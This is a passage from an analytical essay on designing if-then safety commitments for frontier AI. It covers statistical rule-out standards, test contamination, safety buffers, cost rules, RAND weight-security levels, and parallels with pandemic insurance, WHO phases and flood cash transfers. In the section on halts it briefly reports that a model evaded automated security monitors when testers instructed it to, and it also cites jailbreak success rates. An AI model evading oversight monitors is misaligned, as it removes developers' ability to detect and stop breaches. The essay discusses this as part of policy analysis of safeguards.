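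McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, and in half of the main runs they told it whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added about 15 points with this feedback and 8 without it. Whether testers should allow such feedback depends on the threat. A hacker finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but a novice following a recipe for a pathogen may not. Anthropic faced the same choice with SecureBio's questions, on which Opus 4 averaged 45 percent but reached 81 percent when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts. Anthropic used the average because, it reasoned, an attacker could not tell which answers were correct. That seems right for a lone novice but more doubtful for a group with a laboratory, which could test several answers.

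Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds it information. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which elicitation mattered much more than the model version on some tasks. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR treats its published results on how long a task models can complete as reasonable lower bounds. A lower bound can support the claim that a model has a capability, but a rule-out standard requires the developer to show that the model lacks it, which a lower bound can't do.

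Memorised answers have the opposite effect. If the questions were in a model's training data, it may pass without the underlying skill, which raises the pass rate of incapable models. If that rate were 70 percent instead of 40, the response in the example would start for three models in four, and three-quarters of the alarms would be false.

Leaked answers have undermined a test linked to a trigger. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented an improved test of software engineering and described such work as a key component of the Medium risk level for autonomy in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements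 in real-world ability. Anthropic found a smaller leak in its own tests of computational biology, where models sometimes scored well by recalling or looking up published results instead of doing the analysis.

Small samples add another source of error. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the absence of a capability as a claim that needs its own statistical test. They found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

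Even if all 20 novices in the earlier example of a laboratory trial had failed, the true success rate could have been as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The trial would therefore not have ruled out a rate of 10 percent, Karnofsky's threshold. Ruling that out would take 29 novices with no successes, or 46 with one.

Anthropic's trial for Opus 4 had 8 to 10 people in each group, who spent up to two days writing plans for acquiring a bioweapon. Every plan contained critical failures, but even ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 percent. Anthropic looked mainly at the plans' average scores, which were 63 percent with Opus 4 and 25 percent without it, a ratio of about 2.5. It had judged in advance that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Each average had a margin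 of 13 points. If that margin describes the uncertainty in the averages, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, which includes both cut-offs. The measured ratio of 2.5 was therefore weak support for ruling the capability out, and Anthropic did not treat it as enough.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi suggest checking the results as they come in and stopping once they are clear enough. When the capability is absent, this can reduce the number of trials by up to 40 percent on average. It would help most in studies with human volunteers, where every trial is expensive. It would not help if the task were a poor substitute for the real one, because adding volunteers would only give a more precise measure of performance on the wrong task.

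### The buffer

Developers can allow for some of these errors with a buffer. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives three reasons for having one: the tests may not have brought out the model's full capabilities, the developer may need months of warning to prepare, and people may later find ways to get better performance from the same model.

Anthropic's original policy shows how to choose the size of the safety margin. The company promised to test its models every time effective compute, a measure of training compute that also counts better algorithms, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set its tests so that any model too weak to pass them would need at least six times more effective compute to reach the capability of concern. In the worst case, a model narrowly fails to pass one test and its effective compute then grows fourfold before the next, reaching two-thirds of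 the level at which Anthropic expected the danger to begin. Effective compute could grow by another factor of 1.5 before reaching that level, which would give testers time to finish their work.

The calculation is sound only if capability rises fairly steadily with effective compute and the developer can estimate where the danger begins. Both conditions are hard to check in advance. A new training method or a better scaffold could use up the whole buffer between two tests.

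A buffer also causes more false alarms. Suppose the developer in the worked example lowers the pass mark, so that 99 percent of capable models pass and 60 percent of incapable ones do. A fail is now very reassuring, because a model that fails has only a 0.6 percent chance of being capable. But the response starts for 68 percent of models, and about 71 percent of those alarms are false. Whether that is too many depends on how burdensome each alarm is.

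### Matching the evidence to the cost of the response

A simple rule connects the two. Let p be the probability, after testing, that the model has the capability. Let L be the loss to expect if it does and the developer takes no extra precautions, r the share of that loss the response would avert, and C the cost of the response. On average, responding averts a loss of p × r × L, so it is worthwhile when that exceeds C, or

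p > C / (rL)

Suppose L is 500, in any unit, and r is 0.5. Safeguards that cost 10 are justified when p is above 4 percent. A pause in development that costs 150 and averts the same share of the loss is justified only when p is above 60 percent. In the example, p is 37 percent for a model that has passed the tests, so it should get the safeguards but not the pause. For a model that has failed, p is 2 percent, so it should get neither.

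So a commitment that applies one standard of proof to all its responses will probably be wrong about some. A 5 percent standard is about right for the safeguards here and far too low for the pause. Kaur derives a similar rule and uses it to calculate how much testing a developer needs. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model initially seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a clean result must shift the odds by a factor of 100. Showing that a model's rate of harmful answers is half of some worrying level then takes 915 test prompts if that level is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

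The rule compares each response with doing nothing. If the safeguards are already in place and have halved the expected loss to 250, a pause that averted half of what remains would be worth at most 125, which is less than its cost of 150 even if the capability is certain. On these numbers, a pause makes sense mainly when the safeguards are not ready or do not work, which is when an if-then commitment calls for one.

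L is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody has a good estimate of the loss from an AI-assisted catastrophe. If L were 5,000 instead of 500, the pause would be justified above 6 percent, a threshold that a pass would more than meet. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about the pause solely because they estimate L differently.

The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. The developer pays for the safeguards, but most of the loss would fall on other people. A developer that counted only a tenth of the loss would set the threshold for the cheap safeguards at 40 percent instead of 4 percent, and would release a model at 37 percent without them. This is a strong reason to set the standard in advance, preferably with someone outside the company involved.

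### People must still agree on the probability

Setting the standard in advance doesn't determine p, which depends partly on what people believed before the test. Suppose again that one person puts the chance that the next model will be dangerous at 50 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. They have agreed to a 5 percent rule-out standard and accept the same pass rates of 95 and 40 percent.

| Belief before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
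|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 70 percent | 8 percent |
| 1 percent | 2.3 percent | 0.1 percent |

The first person thinks the standard requires safeguards even if the model fails this test, while the second thinks it does not require them even if the model passes. They have signed the same commitment, but whatever the test result, they would disagree about whether it requires safeguards.

They can avoid this by writing the standard in terms of test results. The commitment might require the safeguards for any model that does not fail a named test under stated elicitation conditions. Both people can then check whether the safeguards are required without agreeing on p. But they must first agree on the test and the pass mark, and their different beliefs will lead them to prefer different ones. The second person, at 2.3 percent after a pass, would not think even the cheap safeguards worth their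 cost. That person might still sign, as a concession to the first or in case they are mistaken.

A standard written this way can also go out of date. If testers later learn that the named test misses many capable models, a model's failure on it no longer justifies the reassurance the two people agreed to take from it. Someone must then have the authority to replace the test, and whoever chooses the replacement will have an opinion about p.

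### When every capable model sets off the alarm

A serious objection to rule-out standards is that as models improve, they will all pass the easy tests. If models without the capability passed 95 percent of the time, as often as models with it, a pass would leave the probability in the example unchanged at 20 percent. Nearly every model would trigger the response, and the commitment would amount to a general rule that new models need more safeguards.

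This has already happened to many tests. On a virology test that Anthropic used in 2025, experts averaged 22 percent, and every model in the comparison did better, including the older Sonnet 3.7. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had reached the ceiling on many of its most objective evaluations. The company was relying more on trends over time, which it called noisy, and on reports from staff who used the model, which it called subjective. It also put less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out" in the model's system card.

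The best reply is that when a response costs little, the test that triggers it doesn't need to be very discriminating. In the worked example, putting the safeguards on every model averts an average loss of 50 per model at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 40. Putting them only on models the test flags brings a net gain of 42.4. The test avoids some unnecessary safeguards but misses a few dangerous models, so dropping it would reduce the net gain by only 2.4. Anthropic similarly said of Mythos Preview that once the safeguards for a capability are in place, it matters less whether the model has crossed the threshold.

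That reply fails when the response is expensive, because pausing for every model would cost 150 to avert an average loss of 50. In such cases, a developer needs a second, harder test for the models that pass the first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar company policy, under which in-depth evaluations follow if preliminary ones cannot rule out a capability.

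Suppose capable models pass the harder test 95 percent of the time and incapable ones 10 percent, and that its errors are unrelated to those of the first test. Of the 510 models that passed the first test, about 213 would pass the second, and 85 percent of those would have the capability. That would justify a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Only about 3 percent of the models that failed the second test would have the capability, which is low enough to remove even the cheap safeguards. The developer could keep those safeguards on during the months the harder test takes.

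Developers can also set a higher trigger with its own tests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked whether the model could help expert teams create new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. In a trial, biology PhD graduates used the model to try to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan they produced had critical shortcomings. Specialists consistently produced largely feasible plans. The test could still distinguish the model's help from real expertise, but experts had to judge the plans. Later models may pass this test too, and a developer without a harder one would again have to either apply the response to every model or decide mostly on opinion.

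## Naming the safeguards in advance

An if-then commitment also has to specify what the developer must do when a model meets the trigger condition. If it requires only "adequate" safeguards, people who agree about the test results may still disagree about what is adequate. Drafters can avoid some of that disagreement by naming the safeguards, and how to check each one, before any model needs them.

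### Five kinds of response

The usual responses are to limit what users can obtain from a model, restrict who can use it, delay its release, halt development, or protect its weights.

To limit what users can get from a model, a developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, remove dangerous material from its training data, and run separate models, called classifiers, that block harmful requests and answers. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists several ways to check such measures. The company can have experts attack the system and record how much effort each success takes, offer the public rewards for finding jailbreaks, and measure how quickly staff fix new ones. OpenAI previously reran its capability evaluations on the protected model, but later came to see this approach as flawed. A model might refuse every question on such a test and still answer them for someone who knew the right jailbreak.

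Even a test that uses jailbreaks can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests in jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The chance should be lower in practice, because OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for misuse afterwards. A commitment should therefore specify how well the whole system must resist an attacker with a stated amount of time and skill.

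Restricted access lets some people use abilities that the developer withholds from everyone else. The developer can verify identities, release a model to a small group first, or reserve certain functions for customers it has vetted. To check the restrictions, testers can try to open many accounts without detection, or return under a new name after a ban. The restrictions also hinder some people who would use the model well. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits would prevent some businesses and agencies from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. A commitment should state who qualifies for access, since "trusted users" could mean a dozen laboratories or anyone with a company email address.

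Delaying a model's public release is easy to specify, and anyone can check that the company has complied, but a delay doesn't stop staff from using the model or thieves from trying to steal it. Company policies differ on internal use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability.

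A halt needs a more careful definition. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to "further development" at the Critical level but doesn't define which work that covers, and the company's pauses in August 2026 applied to some training runs and not others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more exact rule for individual training runs and tests. Automated monitors check for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

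This is a rule-out standard on a small scale, because continued doubt leads to a pause. It is fairly expensive, since the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. It also depends on the monitors detecting the problem, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade them when testers told it to.

A developer can rehearse a halt and time it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A rehearsal should also include the people who give the order, because managers may take much longer than 35 seconds to decide to stop a valuable training run. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gave safety drills lower priority and put more emphasis on continuous attacks by testers. These attacks show whether safeguards hold, but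 not whether managers would act.

### RAND's security levels

None of these measures helps much against someone who steals the weights and can run the model without its safeguards. The most common scale for protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), a research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on security and AI. RAND defines the scale's five levels by the attackers a system could probably stop. Level 1 is enough only against amateurs. Level 2 adds the best current practices of ordinary companies but does not address threats from insiders. Levels 3 to 5 are much more demanding.

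| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists and disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can each mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
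| 5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely separate network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

A company can check its protection by paying skilled outsiders to try to break in. At level 4, RAND also recommends repeated attempts to steal the weights themselves. A good result in one area does not make up for a weakness in another. A company with excellent network security could still lose its weights if it is careless about visitors.

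RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about what the higher levels require. On levels 4 and 5, some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company that promises level 4 therefore makes clear which attackers it means to stop, but experts may disagree about whether it can stop them.

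### Specifying the measures or the result

A specified response lists measures that the developer must take. An outcome standard states the result the developer must achieve and lets the developer choose the measures. RAND's security levels can serve as either, since each describes the attackers and lists measures. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security goals but not its lists of measures.

Anthropic's original policy was mostly of the first type. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, with stricter sets for more capable models. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, and first activated ASL-3 in May 2025. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know which safeguards would suit models several generations away.

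Even the detailed ASL-3 standard left room for misunderstanding. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, reports that staff disagreed about its security requirements. Some believed the company had to prevent theft even by technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, while others believed the standard didn't cover such employees. Karnofsky thought stopping those employees was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic could probably have met the narrower requirement without some of the measures it built. A clearer definition of the thieves it had to stop would have helped the company more than a longer list of measures.

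OpenAI's 2025 framework uses an outcome standard for misuse and misalignment. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with a High capability. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards suffice, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. An appendix gives examples of safeguards and tests, but OpenAI does not treat it as a checklist. The company also promises to choose an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but the framework does not specify any.

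*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The criticism is fair, because to show that OpenAI had broken its promise, someone would have to show that it had not reduced a risk enough, and OpenAI decides what is enough. The framework is more specific about security, where it requires practices such as multi-factor authentication and regular outside audits.

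Google DeepMind's policy has become more specific over time. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, offered only "a spectrum of mitigation options". A revision the next year (Google DeepMind, 2025) added a recommended security level for each trigger. The April 2026 version recommends level "2+" for its triggers on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. This is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The framework recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for one that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost.

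These remain recommendations, and Google DeepMind can accept weaker security if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. For limits on what users can do with a model, the framework prescribes a procedure in which staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk, and an internal body decides whether that risk is "acceptable". The company may wait until a model reaches the trigger to choose the safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, welcomes several changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

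Outcome standards have an advantage when methods are changing quickly. Anthropic developed its most accurate classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard after it wrote its policy, so a complete list of measures from 2023 would have left them out. Staff may also follow a list to the letter while ignoring its purpose, especially if they think some items are pointless.

A commitment can avoid much of the trouble with both types by stating a result and the test that will establish it. For example, a developer might promise that a team of outside specialists, with ordinary accounts and 500 hours, will be unable to get a usable answer to any of 20 agreed questions about making a weapon. The developer could use any safeguards it liked. People could still object that 500 hours is too short, but they could do so in advance.

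Developers are also turning to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Google DeepMind requires one for a model that reaches its main triggers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, though it treats full safety cases as something to work towards. A written argument gives critics something definite to examine, but the commitment must still specify how much remaining risk is acceptable.

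### Targets that a company can reach

Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic suggests that safeguards motivate staff best when they are ambitious but achievable. He believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on biological and chemical weapons without something like its policy. Building the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers also had to fit them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and make sure partners offering the models used the same protections. A public goal with the leadership's support gave all these people a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

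The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to invest more in protecting its weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers that a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention from less glamorous improvements that would have protected against many kinds of attack.

The later levels were much less useful as targets. Staff generally understood that ASL-4 and ASL-5 would require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the triggers within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or improve security gradually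 and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

These requirements also put pressure on the people who interpret the tests. If Anthropic had concluded that a model had reached one of the higher triggers, its policy would have required a very damaging pause. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the capability or that the safeguards were on track, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. Requiring a response that nobody can carry out may therefore make the trigger less reliable, because the people interpreting the results know the damage a positive finding would do.

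RAND supports the view that the highest targets were out of reach, stating in 2024 that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading AI companies were between finishing level 2 and reaching level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4.

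But if a company sets only targets it expects to reach, meeting them shows that it has worked hard, and the model may still be too dangerous to release. Karnofsky's account also comes from a single company, and he led the rewrite of its policy. His account is good evidence of what motivates staff, but it does not show that a lower standard of protection would be enough.

Anthropic separated the two purposes in its February 2026 policy, which also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It now publishes a roadmap of "ambitious, yet achievable" goals for itself and recommendations for what the whole industry would need to do to manage the risks. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme.

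A commitment could state the protection that a model needs before release, keep the promise to delay until that protection is in place, and list smaller tasks with dates for reaching it. RAND recommends, for example, developing hardware that would let a company run a model without exposing its weights. A company can't promise security level 5 by next year, but it could promise to fund a prototype of this hardware and publish the results of an attack on it.

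### A ladder of three steps

Responses can also become stricter as evidence accumulates, starting with the least burdensome steps, as the cost rule in the previous section implies. Whether the developer can undo a step also matters. A developer can stop extra monitoring if the alarm proves false, but it can't take back published model weights.

Some companies already use graduated responses. Google DeepMind's current framework has lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. At these levels, the company assesses the remaining risk but does not require a safety case. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first responded to Astra by tightening its controls and pausing only the internal work that did not yet meet them.

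The ladder below is a template for a commitment on AI-assisted bioweapons. It uses the quick tests and the harder test from the previous section's example. In that example, a model that passed the quick tests had a 37 percent chance of having the capability, and one that also passed the harder test had an 85 percent chance. The other numbers are only illustrations.

| Step | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
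| 1. Prepare | The model comes within 10 points of the pass mark on the quick tests | Within a week, the developer starts monitoring biology requests for misuse, books the harder test and begins building the safeguards for step 2 |
| 2. Restrict | The model passes the quick tests | The developer releases the model only after an outside team has spent 500 hours without getting a usable answer to any of 20 secret questions, and after securing the weights against the attackers in RAND's level 3; vetted researchers may apply for exemptions |
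| 3. Halt | The model passes the harder test, and a safeguard from step 2 is missing or has failed | Within a day, the developer withdraws the model and stops training it and any more capable model; work resumes when an outside tester confirms that the safeguards are in place |

Step 1 fails if capabilities jump. A new training method might take a model from far below the pass mark to well above it between two rounds of tests, leaving no time to prepare. Secure buildings and special hardware take years to plan and install, so a developer that expects to need them has to start before any test gives a warning. The developer might also respond to a warning by changing the pass mark. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to update an alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and that the model is still far from the trigger. That makes sense when the first threshold was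 too sensitive, but a company could use the same provision to postpone the work after every warning.

Step 2 could fail because 500 hours is very little compared with the time millions of users will have after release. The secret questions might also leak, and the developer could then block those 20 and miss similar ones. Exemptions could pile up until many people had access to the dangerous material, even if each exemption seemed reasonable. These weaknesses are easier to fix if the outside team repeats its attack every few months with new questions, and if the developer must restore the restrictions whenever the team succeeds. Better testing would not help against a state that stole the weights, because level 3 isn't designed to stop a state from doing so.

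The main weakness of step 3 is that it requires a positive result from a slow test, so a developer could avoid the halt by postponing the test or arguing over its design. The commitment could include a deadline, so that the result counts as positive if the test is unfinished after 90 days. Some models would then face a halt on evidence too weak to justify one under the cost rule, but without a deadline the developer could put off the most expensive step indefinitely.

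## How pre-agreed triggers have worked in other fields

Insurers, health agencies and aid organisations faced the same problems in drafting triggers before AI companies did, and real emergencies have tested some of their triggers. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) explain in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that pre-agreed triggers let officials make the difficult decision before a crisis, so they can act fast when it comes and political pressure has less time to build. They argue that a good trigger is simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed beforehand. The World Bank's pandemic insurance had an objective trigger that was agreed beforehand, but it still disappointed most of the people it was meant to help.

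### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The Ebola crisis of 2014 in West Africa showed how slowly donors raise money for an outbreak. The World Bank responded by setting up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, or PEF, for the world's poorest countries. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) describes two separate pots of money. The "cash window" held donors' money, which a steering body could release at its discretion. The "insurance window" provided up to $425 million of cover for three years from July 2017. Investors and insurers put up that money in return for premiums, and they would lose some or all of it if an outbreak met a fixed list of conditions. For a coronavirus, the conditions were:

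- at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries belonging to the World Bank's lending arms
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20 percent of cases
- exponential growth in the number of cases

An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, checked these conditions against data from the World Health Organization (WHO). Its rulings were final and bound both the Bank and the investors.

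The terms for Ebola were similar. ContagionLive's *Contagion Connect podcast tackles pandemic bonds* says the first payment was $45 million, due once 250 people had died, at least 20 of them outside the country where the outbreak began. An Ebola epidemic broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, and confirmed deaths passed 250 that December. *Ebola deaths pass pandemic cat bond trigger*, from the catastrophe bond trade publication Artemis, reported that nothing would be paid until the disease spread abroad. The epidemic lasted until 2020, but deaths in other countries never reached 20, and the insurance paid nothing. Asked why, a World Bank official told Strohecker of Reuters that the bonds covered cross-border events.

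That was true, and the death count left little to dispute. Critics objected to the condition itself. Jonas (2019), in *Pandemic bonds*, described the bonds as "designed to fail in Ebola" and argued that the scheme had drained potential resources from the Congo. The condition was also hard to reconcile with the facility's purpose. According to *The devil's in the detail*, a 2025 scholarly appraisal, the Bank meant the money to stop large outbreaks from becoming pandemics. But the insurance could pay only after a disease had crossed a border and killed 20 people on the other side, when the best chance to contain it might have passed. The steering body, which didn't have to wait for that, released $50 million from the cash window for the same epidemic.

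COVID-19 easily met the conditions on deaths and spread, but the growth condition delayed the payment. On 9 April 2020, when the disease had killed about 100,000 people worldwide, AIR Worldwide ruled that cases in the eligible countries were not growing exponentially, as Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic* reported. A week later, using data up to 13 April, the firm ruled that they were. The insurance then paid $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, which was all of one $150 million class of cover and a sixth of another worth $275 million. On 27 April the steering body divided the money among 64 countries, which received about $3 million each on average, and all of it had arrived by the end of September.

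The Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the conditions were met, or 0.62 percent of the world total, which makes the payment look early. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, replies that those cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a severe crisis across many countries had been clear well before. The low count may also reflect a lack of testing. Madhav and colleagues note that the countries most in need of such money often lack the laboratories to confirm enough cases to meet the trigger. Discretionary funding was faster. *Consider inequality*, written before the insurance had paid, reports that the World Bank Group had just approved a $1.9 billion package for developing countries, nearly ten times what the insurance eventually provided.

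The COVID-19 payment does not prove that the trigger was sound. Meenan, a specialist in disaster finance, thinks the growth condition might easily have blocked the payment if reported cases had followed a slightly different path. It is unclear why the condition was included. It made a payout less likely, so it should have reduced the premiums that donors paid. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* quotes Jonas's view that the Bank reduced the chance of a payout to make the bonds attractive to investors. Meenan doubts that investors wanted this particular condition, since it made their risk harder to judge and gave them a reason to charge more.

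Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance paid out almost twice that, so they did well in purely financial terms. But that result required the worst pandemic in a century. The Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

### The pandemic phases of 2009

WHO's trigger had the opposite fault. It set off an expensive response to a disease that turned out milder than most experts had feared. In 2009 the agency ranked the threat from new influenza viruses on a six-phase scale. The top phase, a pandemic, required outbreaks in the general community in at least two countries in one WHO region and in at least one other region (Medical Xpress, 2013). The rule depended only on how far the virus had spread, not on how ill it made people.

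The main account of what followed is WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), in which a committee of outside experts reviewed the agency's response. Some governments had signed advance contracts with vaccine manufacturers that took effect when WHO declared Phase 6, so a rule for tracking a virus also determined when those governments had to buy vaccine.

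WHO raised its pandemic alert for H1N1, or swine flu, from Phase 3 to Phase 6 in less than seven weeks. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, declared the pandemic on 11 June 2009 on the unanimous advice of an emergency committee. By then more than 70 countries had reported cases. Chan said in the announcement that the pandemic would probably be of moderate severity and that most patients were recovering fully, often without treatment.

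Many people found it hard to understand how a pandemic could be moderate. Governments had spent years preparing for bird flu, which killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, and a page on WHO's website said that pandemics caused "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The official definition did not require a pandemic to be severe. When staff noticed the mismatch, they changed some of the web pages without announcing it, and critics concluded that WHO had quietly dropped severity from the definition in order to declare a pandemic. IP-Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010) records the accusation and the agency's denial.

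Some critics went further and accused WHO of rushing the declaration to enrich the vaccine companies. The review committee, which had full access to internal documents, found no evidence of this and concluded that WHO had held back until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. But WHO had made the suspicion worse by keeping the names of its emergency committee's members secret until August 2010, when it also disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest.

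The first vaccine became available about five months after governments ordered it. By the time there was enough for everyone who wanted it, the public in some countries had lost interest, and trials had shown that most people needed one dose instead of the expected two. Governments were left with millions of unused doses, while many poorer countries had little or no vaccine.

There is a case for including severity in the definition, since a government deciding whether to vaccinate everyone cares a great deal about how many people a virus will kill. IP-Watch's *WHO declares flu pandemic over; experts behind response to be revealed* (2010) reports that Chan herself acknowledged that experts widely agreed the phases needed review on this point.

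But governments had to order before anyone knew how severe the pandemic was. The early figures were alarming. In a study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill and 41 percent of those died, and the disease was hitting young people unusually hard. As late as August, advisers to the US president described a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle of that range was about five times the actual toll. If the contracts had required proof of severity, governments would have ordered months later, and in a pandemic as bad as the early data suggested, many people would have died because of the delay.

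The WHO review therefore recommended that the agency keep defining a pandemic by its spread and assess severity separately. It would do so with agreed indicators, such as hospital admissions and deaths, and practise on seasonal influenza every year. The review also recommended fewer phases, perhaps three, because the old scale had more phases than there were different responses. This seems right, and the vaccine contracts could have worked in a similar way. They could have reserved factory capacity when Phase 6 was declared and let governments decide the number of doses once they knew more. Manufacturers would have charged for that flexibility, but it might have been worth the price, since one dose per person turned out to be enough.

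### Cash before the flood in Bangladesh

In July 2020 the UN's World Food Programme sent money to poor households along the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh shortly before an extreme flood. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trigger for the payments worked and evaluates their effects.

The trigger had two stages. The first required a ten-day forecast showing a more than 50 percent chance that the river's flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second over three consecutive days, which happens about once in five years. This stage released no cash, but when the forecast met the condition on 4 July, staff began telephoning people on existing lists of vulnerable households to check their details. The second stage required a five-day forecast that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The forecast met this condition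 on 11 July, and the first payments went out three days later. Forecasters expected the river to peak at the main measuring station on 17 July.

Each household received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* puts this at $53, so the 23,434 payments came to about $1.2 million. On average, the money arrived seven days before the flood peaked locally. In the previous severe flood, in 2019, similar aid arrived about 100 days after the peak.

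Pople and colleagues could not run a randomised trial in an emergency, so they compared households that were paid with households on the same lists that were not. To save time, the programme had paid through a single mobile-money company, and households without an active account there got nothing. The researchers surveyed about 9,000 households by telephone roughly three months later and found modest benefits.

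| | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Children ate at least three meals the day before | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Household moved livestock to safety before the flood | 17% | 21% |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last row shows the largest effect but has the weakest evidence, because it comes from a smaller survey that asked people to recall the flood five months later. By then the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, although adults in the households that received money were eating better.

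The two groups were alike in most ways the researchers could check, but the recipients had slightly more schooling. They might also have been better off to begin with, since nobody had measured their income or savings beforehand. The study compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show that paying before a flood is better than paying promptly after it. The extra precautions suggest that it is, because money that comes after a flood can't help people move their animals before it. But the payment may also have worked as a warning, in which case a text message might have had some of the same effect for much less money.

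### What made the difference

The cases differ in several ways that matter to anyone writing an AI trigger.

| | Pandemic insurance | Pandemic phases | Flood payments | AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Counts of cases and deaths, and a growth formula | Spread between countries, as experts judged it | A river forecast | Capability tests, as the developer judges them |
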